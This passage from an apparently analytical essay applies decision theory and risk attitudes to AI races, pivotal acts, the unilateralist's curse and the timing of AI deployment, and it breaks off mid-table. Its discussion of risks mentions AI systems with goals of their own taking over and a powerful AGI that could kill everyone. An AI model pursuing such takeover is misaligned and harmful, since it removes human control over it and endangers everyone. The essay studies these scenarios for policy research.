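or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Knowledge changes these choices. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the gap Δ between the best two teams decides the matter. The leader can then afford a safety level of Δ/e before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to undercut it. (Both formulas again stop at 1.) For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

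| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this table, the danger is always greater with five teams than with two, and it is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to decide how careful to be based on the average case. If it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to cut corners on safety.

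Both patterns have exceptions. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can lower the risk. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. That is less true now that developers can compare their systems on public tests.

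The teams maximise expected utility, so a concave utility function would have the same effect in the model as lower enmity. If five ignorant teams with μ = 1 value a rival's success at half of their own, they choose a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a square-root utility function, the utility of a rival's success rises to 0.71, their enmity e falls to 0.29, and the chance of disaster drops to 32%. At full enmity a concave function changes nothing, because a team then distinguishes only two outcomes, its own success and everything else. Giving losses extra weight doesn't help either, because a team that values every result of standing aside at 0 can't get a result it considers worse by racing.

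### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Advocates of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with such a game between two countries and change the payoffs in three steps. Only the order of the numbers matters in their argument. The table shows one country's payoffs.

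| Version of the game | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The value of a mutual race falls from 2 to 1 because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. An AI with goals of its own could take over, or someone could use an obedient one to seize power. A rival could start a preventive war. A series of smaller shocks could end in collapse, or people could gradually hand over control until they can't take it back. Making AI do what its operators want would remove only the first of these dangers. Much of the remaining danger depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which change slowly.

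A race also leaves less time for technical research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives. And a test that finds a system dangerous is of little use to a developer who can't risk falling behind by stopping.

Racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not get a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a system at capability level 30 might defeat rivals at level 15 but not rivals just behind it. Rivals can also steal a model or sabotage the data centre that trains it. On a common five-level cybersecurity scale, most observers put AI companies at level two or three, but only level five stops a determined and well-resourced state.

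Finally, the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can share safety research, agree on tests, check each other's compliance and lower the risk of war. The result is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races.

The argument depends on this last change more than it may seem to. After the prize has shrunk to 3, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival would be enough reason to race. Holding back becomes the better reply to a rival's restraint only when mutual restraint is worth more than an unopposed lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum meet this condition by adding the benefits of cooperation. They could also have lowered the value of racing alone when they counted the risks, since a country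 that races by itself can lose control too.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all three attitudes to risk favour racing, as long as the rival's choice doesn't depend on the country's. The country does better by racing than by holding back whether or not the rival races, so no degree of outcome risk aversion favours holding back. A loss weight doesn't lower the value of racing either, because racing never leaves the country worse off than holding back would.

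In the trust dilemma, different attitudes to risk lead to different choices. Showing how requires treating the payoffs as real amounts, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't do. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 1/3.

| Attitude | Holds back if the rival's chance of holding back is above |
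|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | 33% |
| Outcome risk aversion, square-root utility | 66% |
| Outcome risk aversion, Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² | 58% |
| Difference-making risk aversion, loss weight 2 | 20% |

Outcome risk aversion favours racing here, though it favoured the slowdown in the five-strategy example, where the agreement was certain to come about if the company backed it. A country that holds back gets 5 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races, while a country that races gets 3 or 1 in the same two cases. Racing is therefore the cautious choice for a country that mainly fears ending up with 0. A country with a loss weight worries instead that its rival would have held back, in which case its own decision to race leaves it two units worse off, a loss it counts twice.

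A mutual race is a gamble, although the reasoning so far treats each payoff as certain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that extinction might be much worse than a rival's decisive lead. Suppose that being dominated is worth 0 and extinction −4, and that a mutual race has a 62.5% chance of ending at 4 and a 37.5% chance of ending in extinction. The race's average payoff is still 1, so a risk-neutral country that expects its rival to race will race too. A country that follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² values the mutual race at −4 + 0.625² × 8, or about −0.9, and would rather be dominated. A country that gives losses a weight of 2 values it at 0.625 × 4 − 2 × 0.375 × 4 = −0.5 and also holds back. Aversion to bad outcomes therefore favours racing when the main danger is an untrustworthy rival, but holding back when the main danger is the technology.

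A country's choice may also affect its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races helps to convince its rival that restraint is hopeless. If this effect is strong enough, it can make holding back the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the rival holds back 80% of the time when the country does, but only 10% of the time when it races. With the advocates' own payoffs, holding back then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 for racing.

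This matters only if the rival is not already committed to a race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw no full race under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues took a similar view of China in 2026, noting that the US government had allowed Nvidia to sell China some powerful chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival will race whatever happens.

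### The premises turned against the race

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises behind the race but argue that they are reasons not to race. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves.

Racing for a decisive lead makes war more likely. A superintelligence that could disable a nuclear deterrent would threaten the survival of every other nuclear power, so each would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race itself. But if it didn't understand the stakes, there would be no one to race against. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. And if the rival expects to win, the race must be close, so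 nobody has time to spare for safety.

Racing for a decisive lead also raises the risk of losing control of AI. Rivals could match gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, which leaves researchers the least time to develop methods of control. A system that can defeat any army would also be especially dangerous to lose control of. Even if its owners keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions as easily as they could overpower a foreign state, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

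A state has to get past all three dangers to win. If, for illustration, it had an 80% chance of getting past each one, it would succeed about 51% of the time. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and give payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a risk-neutral country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11%, compared with 33% under the payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Both sets of payoffs rank the outcomes in the same order, but the trust needed depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than an unopposed lead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise argue from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

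The argument works best against someone who wants to race because the prize is enormous and sudden. It works less well against someone who accepts that the dangers are real but thinks they are small, because Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. The same premises also make coming second terrible, as their example of the 10% and 20% risks shows.

It is also uncertain whether a race would lead to preventive war. Rendall and colleagues list war as one of three risks of racing, along with being overtaken and losing control. But they note that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over a computing project that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

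### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner answered the worry about control by arguing that a healthy lead gives "room to maneuver", because the leader can give up part of it to make time for safety work. The United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead does mean a safer AI when all capabilities are public, because the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 still leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 lets the winner take every precaution. If enmity is only 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough to take every precaution. However, leads tend to be small when many teams compete. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1), which for μ = 2 is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The lead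 also has to come from greater capability, because a team that gets ahead by skipping precautions has already given up the safety that the lead was meant to provide.

Rendall and colleagues raise political objections. The plan seems to assume that China won't attack first, and that the United States could later either intimidate it into accepting a safety regime or defeat it with bearable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to spend its lead on safety, but they say the Trump administration has shown little interest in the subject. And the leader may not know how much time it has, since an apparent lead of a year could be only weeks if spies have copied its model.

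Racing would be a less extreme gamble if the leader could be relied on to slow down in time, and a risk-averse person might then support it. She would want to know what obliges the leader to slow down. A risk-neutral person would also want to know, but would accept a weaker guarantee if the potential gain were large enough.

### A small race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how far people's attitudes to risk affect what they do in a race. They recruited participants online and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company in a technology race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also immediately earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and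 0.6 for Safe.

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end got 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, as a measure of their risk preferences.

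The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. On average, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more Safe choices at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference. They added the 10% group later. Participants' choice of gamble didn't predict whether they chose Unsafe in the race.

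Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival's last move was Unsafe, with a coefficient of about 0.61 (p = 0.002). This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The estimate applies to players who had just played Safe and whose lead or deficit was average for the sample.

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the study's title suggests. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players were more likely to switch to Unsafe the further behind they were (p = 0.048). This result is not significant if the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.11). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. The effects of position and of the rival's last move both come from exploratory analysis. In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos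 and Han preregistered, the effect of the rival's last move narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). They also warn against reading these associations as causal, because each player's moves depend on both players' earlier moves.

The rules may explain why risk preferences made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and gets 59 points. Playing Unsafe just once wins the race outright. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe round out of nine creates only a 10% chance of a setback, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. Losers get few points anyway, so a setback leaves a winner little worse off than losing would have. Apart from ties, players get nearly everything or nearly nothing, so an aversion to risk could hardly change which choice is best.

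The experiment is even weaker evidence about attitudes to a real race. The bonus for the whole session was at most £5, and a choice between gambles worth at most £1.40 is a poor guide to how someone would weigh the risk of extinction. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and no one could cause or prevent a catastrophe for everyone else, so the study can't test whether people are averse to bad outcomes for the world or to doing harm themselves. Every participant also had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition.

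The link with the rival's last move does fit Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that racing between states provokes more racing. If governments react the same way, a country deciding whether to race can't treat its rival's choice as fixed, whatever its attitude to risk. But this would still be a fact about how people behave, and someone averse to bad outcomes could accept every result of the experiment while thinking that the participants should have chosen differently.

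## A unilateral pivotal act

A country that won a race for a decisive lead would still have to stop slower rivals from building a dangerous system later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that only a pivotal act could do this.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks an act is necessary

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that the technology will spread, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

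A careful group can't solve this problem by building only weak, harmless systems. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but doesn't stop somebody else from destroying the world six months later. While few or no others have AGI, the group has to do something big enough to stop everyone else from doing so. His usual example is destroying the world's AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

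Yudkowsky also thinks that no weak AI could carry out a pivotal act. A system that can stop every other project can also kill everyone, so people would be relying on its builders to have designed it not to. They would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, since a failure would leave nobody to try again, and he doesn't think anyone is on course to succeed.

Accepting such a plan does not require a taste for gambling. Yudkowsky's support for it depends on what he expects to happen otherwise. He writes that if a powerful AGI could do the job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, "I'll take it". Suppose, to simplify, that an act offers a 50% chance of human survival. Two people with the same attitude to risk could still disagree about it, because someone who puts the chance of survival without the act at 5% would expect it to add 45 percentage points, while someone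 who puts that chance at 80% would expect it to subtract 30.

### Critch's objections and the replies

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he doesn't conclude that the first group should shut the others down by force. Well before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate AI, so the company doesn't have to do everything itself at the last minute.

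Critch worries mainly about how intending to carry out a pivotal act affects a group in the years before it can do so. The group has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and other institutions won't want to work with it. As the group grows and its members know each other less well, they may begin to suspect colleagues with different opinions of disloyalty. If the group gets a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before their rivals can defend themselves, and could act rashly. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the head of such a company would have reason to fear the staff, because people who would attack a rival for the greater good might also turn on their employer.

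The intention also affects rivals, because employees change jobs and take news of the plan with them. Other companies then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks.

These harms can arise even if the group never acts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 30% chance of being the first to obtain a suitable system, and that its act would then raise the chance of survival from 50% to 60%. The act adds 3 percentage points overall. In the other 70% of cases, the plan has only alarmed the group's rivals. If they take more risks as a result, and this cuts the chance of survival by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, the plan subtracts 3.5 points overall and does more harm than good. But if survival is only 5% likely without the act and 10% likely with it, the act adds 1.5 points, and cutting 5% by a tenth subtracts only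 0.35. Critch's objection is therefore less persuasive to someone who thinks survival is already unlikely.

Critch wants humanity to develop ways of shutting down runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan or build them. He proposes a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each make part of the change. In his example, different institutions would design, build and install a far more secure internet with a network of devices that can shut down rogue AI. Because the change would happen piece by piece, fewer people would feel threatened. He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

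Yudkowsky replies that the proposal sounds less frightening than his own only because it is vaguer. He asks who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. A reader of Critch's first post argues that people who favour pivotal acts mostly don't believe anyone can persuade the United Nations or "humanity" to act, and that they would generally agree with Critch if they did.

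Rob Bensinger, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, worries that a process with more steps and participants will have more points of failure and more delays. He expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones even without those delays. He also objects to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. He argues that someone who sees only a 10% chance that an act will be necessary should still want people to have thought about it, because otherwise humanity gives up in that 10% of cases. He gives about a 2–5% chance that, if the future is saved, a pivotal process will have saved it. Another commenter gives the same 2–5% to planned pivotal acts, and neither estimate is based on data.

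Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (making AI do what people intend), denies that any single act has to be pivotal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in several ways, such as speeding up safety research and convincingly demonstrating the risk. A company with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano concedes that persuading governments to impose such restrictions would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he thinks it is still much more likely than Yudkowsky estimates human survival to be. On this view, a pivotal act could be better than doing nothing and still be worse than ordinary politics.

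*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a middle position. It prefers the term "AI defense system" to "pivotal act" because nobody yet knows what form the protection would take, but agrees with Yudkowsky that providing it would require a sufficiently powerful aligned AI.

More recent evidence hasn't settled how bleak the baseline is. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that safety methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, slightly stronger one, and that the sharp jump in ability Yudkowsky expected hasn't come, even though AI already does much of the work in AI research. One commenter replies that it's no surprise the jump hasn't come yet, because AI research still depends heavily on people. Another mentions that the institute Yudkowsky co-founded now campaigns for a treaty to stop development, which would be a coordinated strategy rather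 than a unilateral one.

### Saving some worlds and ruining others

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity either survives or dies out, with a 50% chance of survival without a pivotal act and a 60% chance with one. Suppose also that whether humanity would survive with the act is independent of whether it would survive without it. The act then prevents extinction in 30% of cases (0.5 × 0.6) and causes it in 20% (0.5 × 0.4). The alternative is incremental work that raises the chance of survival by five percentage points and never causes extinction.

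The act stochastically dominates the incremental work, so outcome risk aversion can't favor the incremental work, but a loss weight can. With a loss weight of λ, the act scores 30 − 20λ and the incremental work scores 5, so the incremental work scores higher when λ exceeds 1.25.

Now suppose that survival is 5% likely without the act and 10% likely with it, and that incremental work would add one percentage point. The act saves the world in 9.5% of cases and ruins it in 4.5%.

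| | Act raises survival from 50% to 60% | Act raises survival from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| World saved by the act | 30% | 9.5% |
| World ruined by the act | 20% | 4.5% |
| Gain from incremental work | 5 points | 1 point |
| Incremental work beats the act if λ exceeds | 1.25 | about 1.9 |
| Standing aside beats the act if λ exceeds | 1.5 | about 2.1 |

In the bleaker case, a person has to be considerably more averse to doing harm before she rejects the act. With the average loss weight that Brown and colleagues found, 1.955, she would narrowly prefer incremental work to the act, but would still choose the act over standing aside.

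The thresholds in the last row equal the factor by which the act multiplies the odds of survival. Going from 50% to 60% changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:2, a factor of 1.5. Going from 5% to 10% changes them from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of about 2.1. Christiano and Yudkowsky both advise people who think humanity is doomed to maximise the logarithm of the odds of success, which also measures improvement by this factor. They give a different reason, which is that they want people to be ready for lucky breaks instead of relying entirely on one convenient assumption about how alignment might be easy.

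The independence assumption says that the act's chance of success is the same whether or not the world would have survived without it. Bensinger disagrees, and compares a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock. If nothing else can open the lock, no world would have survived without the act, so the act can't ruin one. Even with a 50% baseline, an act might succeed in every world that would have survived anyway and in some that would not. It would then score +10 at any loss weight and always beat the incremental work. Someone who objects to a pivotal act because it might do harm therefore needs a reason to think it would fail in otherwise safe worlds. Critch provides one when he argues that a frightened or overconfident group could act rashly in a world that others were already making safer.

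### Why bleak odds favour a gamble

An ice hockey team that is one goal down with a minute left often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. This makes a heavier defeat more likely, but that would be little worse for the team than a narrow one. In the discussion under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a commenter sceptical of pivotal acts argues similarly that people who think doom from AI is very likely may favour acts that increase variance, while people who are only somewhat more optimistic may be much less keen.

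The gamble is attractive because it raises the chance of survival, not because it raises variance. When survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, the variance is s(1 − s), where s is the chance of survival. Raising s from 5% to 10% increases the variance from 0.0475 to 0.09, while raising it from 50% to 60% reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.24, yet both changes are improvements. When extinction is nearly certain, there is very little variance, so any modest improvement in the chance of survival increases it.

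Adding a third outcome shows how much the baseline matters to someone averse to bad outcomes. Let catastrophe again be worth 0, a middling future 50 and a very good one 100. Suppose that standing aside gives an even chance of catastrophe or a middling future, while an act gives a 40% chance of a very good future and a 60% chance of catastrophe. A risk-neutral person prefers the act, by 40 to 25 in expected value. A person whose utility for the middling future is 90 on the same scale prefers to stand aside, by 45 to 40 in expected utility.

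If standing aside has only a 5% chance of leading to a middling future, an act with a 10% chance of a very good future and a 90% chance of catastrophe is better. The act is worth 10 to both people, while standing aside is worth 2.5 to the first and 4.5 to the second. Even someone who thought a middling future was as good as a very good one would value standing aside at only 5. No degree of outcome risk aversion can reverse this, because the act is more likely to produce the best future than standing aside is to avoid catastrophe.

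A very cautious person can accept a gamble that will probably fail if she is pessimistic enough about the alternative. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is therefore about the chance of survival without a pivotal act. Even if they all agreed that an act had a 10% chance of success, those who put the chance of survival without it at 5% would support it, while those who put that chance at 50% would oppose it.

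### The unilateralist's curse

Different groups will estimate the baseline differently, and a pivotal act needs only one of them to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, and rabbits became the country's most reviled pest. Many others could have brought them, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm.

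In this model, each agent wants what is best for everyone and estimates the value of an action with a random error. Suppose a pivotal act would lower the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and the error in each company's estimate of that effect has a standard deviation of ten points. A single company then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would help. If each company acts on its own estimate, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 29% with two companies, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

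In this example, the most optimistic company decides what happens, and the more companies there are, the further its estimate is likely to exceed the truth. This happens even though no company is selfish or biased and their average estimate becomes more accurate as their number grows. The most optimistic company may be too hopeful about its own system or too pessimistic about what will happen if it doesn't act. Either mistake makes the act look better than it is, so a company that thinks the outlook without a pivotal act is bleak enough to justify one has a particular reason to check that belief.

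This is an error in estimating the act's value, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses a simpler model to show why. Suppose that an act is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, with equal stakes either way, and that each of five companies independently judges it correctly 75% of the time. A company that judges the act helpful makes a difference by acting only if the other four don't act. If they all follow their own judgement, their inaction means that all four judged the act harmful. One favourable judgement against four equally reliable unfavourable ones leaves a 1 in 28 chance (about 4%) that the act is helpful, compared with 75% based on the company's own judgement alone.

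A risk-neutral company needs this correction as much as a risk-averse one does, because it wants to know how much good the act would do in the cases where its decision matters, and its first estimate doesn't measure that. A risk-averse company would make the same correction and then apply its attitude to risk to the result.

The reasoning has a twist, because if every company held back for this reason, inaction would no longer reveal anything, and each could trust its own judgement again. In the solution, a company with a favourable judgement acts only some of the time. With five companies the probability is about 43%, and with fifteen it is about 15%. The method changes the mistakes they make:

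| How five companies decide | Chance that they carry out a harmful act | Chance that they miss a helpful act |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 76% | 0.1% |
| Each corrects for the curse without consulting the others | 43% | 14% |
| They take a majority vote | 10% | 10% |

The correction helps, but a vote does much better because it uses everyone's information. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how high an agent's estimate of an act's value should be before the agent acts. If the true values of possible acts and the errors in estimating them both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four only if it is above 1. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people will usually manage such calculations. For people who can't, they recommend sharing information or deferring to a vote or an existing institution,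 even for someone who still believes the majority is wrong.

Unlike the agents in the model, real AI companies read the same research and may make the same mistakes, so four rivals' doubts may be worth much less than four independent judgements. A rival may also have failed to act because it had no suitable system, in which case its inaction is no evidence of what it thought of the act. However, Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents lack the means because they decided earlier that the step was a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. A company that had spent years planning a pivotal act would therefore be wrong to ignore rivals that had rejected the plan at the start.

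One objection to this deference is that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good by defying their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successful acts of defiance may be easier to remember. Earlier societies may also have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was useful. The historical record is a poor guide to pivotal acts in any case, because people survived the failures in it and could learn from them.

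### Whether a planned act speeds up a race

The online post *Claim* argues that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race, and supports this with a simple game. The post relies on software for the algebra, without a careful check of the results, so they are worth working through.

Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing may end in catastrophe, but otherwise a developer does better if it succeeds first than if its rival does. If the first to succeed can carry out a pivotal act, it stops the other project, so there is only one chance of catastrophe even when both race. If it can't, both projects continue, and both have to turn out well to avoid catastrophe.

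Suppose that the present situation is worth 0, catastrophe −100, one's own success 20 and the rival's success 10, and that each project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are invented. The table shows one developer's expected payoff:

| | Neither races | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner can stop the other project | 0 | −4 | −12 | −8 |
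| The winner can't stop the other project | 0 | −4 | −12 | −26.4 |

Without a pivotal act, each developer does better by holding back, whatever the other does. With a pivotal act available, holding back is still better if the other developer holds back, but racing is better if the other races, with a payoff of −8 rather than −12. The pivotal act therefore creates a trust dilemma, as the post's main claim suggests. In this game, outcome risk aversion can't keep a developer out of a race that its rival has begun, because the chance of catastrophe is 20% whether or not it joins, and joining gives it an even chance of coming first.

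Mutual restraint can survive a small chance of mistakes, although the post claims it never can. (Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives this trembling-hand perfect.) In the example, a developer does better by holding back as long as it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race, so a small chance of a mistake wouldn't make it race.

The game also ignores that developers skip precautions when they race, so it understates the danger of a race that a planned act sets off. But it assumes that the world stays safe if both developers hold back, which Yudkowsky denies. If a third party has more than a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in that case, mutual restraint is worth less than −4. A developer that could carry out a successful pivotal act would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

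## Early deployment or waiting: the models of Jones and Bostrom

A developer with no rival to stop must still decide when to deploy a powerful system widely. The example with five strategies left out this decision. Two models of it differ greatly on how much extinction risk is worth accepting. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) mainly weighs the risk against faster economic growth, while *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) mainly weighs it against longer lives.

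### When to switch off a dangerous source of growth

Suppose that an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g in each year that it runs, and that each of those years also brings a probability δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Society can switch the AI off whenever it likes and keep the living standard it has reached. A planner who maximises expected utility chooses T to make

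e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

as large as possible, where u is the utility of a year's consumption and extinction has a utility of 0. (In the model all the growth and danger arrive at once, so T strictly measures how intensively society uses the AI, but it is easier to think in years.)

One more year costs the planner δ × u(c), the chance of losing everything. It gains her g × c × u′(c), which is the extra consumption multiplied by the utility of a little more consumption. She should stop when the two are equal, or

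u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, so the rule is to keep running the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. Jones puts the value at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 there and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year.

He takes g to be 10%, five times the normal American growth rate, and δ to be 1%, a figure he calls "completely made up". The AI should then run until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 years of consumption to 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If today's consumption is 1, the standard utility function gives a value of life of

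- ū + ln c, when γ = 1 (log utility)
- ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), when γ is above 1

where the constant ū makes the value equal 6 today. With log utility, ū is 6, so ln c has to reach 4. Consumption then grows 55-fold, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, ū is 7, and 7c − 1 reaches 10 when c is only 1.57.

| Curvature γ | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
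| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year only a sixth better. If a planner with this utility function ran the AI for 40 years, her expected utility would be 0.67 × 6.98, or about 4.7, well below the 6 she would get by never starting. The log planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction to raise her expected utility by only 12%, from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, even though consumption rises 55-fold if humanity survives.

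If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's value of life, so all three planners refuse to start. The decision to start doesn't depend on γ, because the three utility functions assign the same value to a small gain from today's position and differ only over large gains. How long the log planner would run the AI is also very sensitive to the risk. At a yearly risk of 1.5%, she would run it for less than seven years instead of 40, with a total risk of about 10%.

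Rich and poor people would disagree too, because a year of life is worth more to someone who consumes more. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, a person who consumes half the average would want the AI to run for more than five years, at a total risk of 10%, while a person who consumes twice the average would refuse even at 1%.

### A one-time risk and longer lives

In the second model, the whole risk comes once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year. The planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone who will ever live and adopts the AI if the risk is below

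1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

When γ = 2, utility approaches a ceiling of 7 a year as consumption grows. Each year counts for 2% less than the one before (1% for mortality and 1% for discounting net of births), so welfare can't exceed 7/0.02 = 350. Because consumption is finite, welfare falls short of this by 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25 without AI and by 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3 with it. AI therefore raises welfare from 325 to 341.7, which makes the highest acceptable risk 4.9%. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, welfare would rise only to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1%.

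If the AI also halves mortality, so that people live for 200 years on average, the ceiling rises to 7/0.015, or about 467, and the cutoff rises to 29%. Curvature limits how much wealth can add to a year of life, but not the number of years. As Jones puts it, lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units". Most of the increase in the cutoff comes from the longer lives, since the cutoff would be about 26% even if growth stayed at 2%. With mortality halved, the cutoff is at least 25% for any value of γ.

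| Curvature γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|
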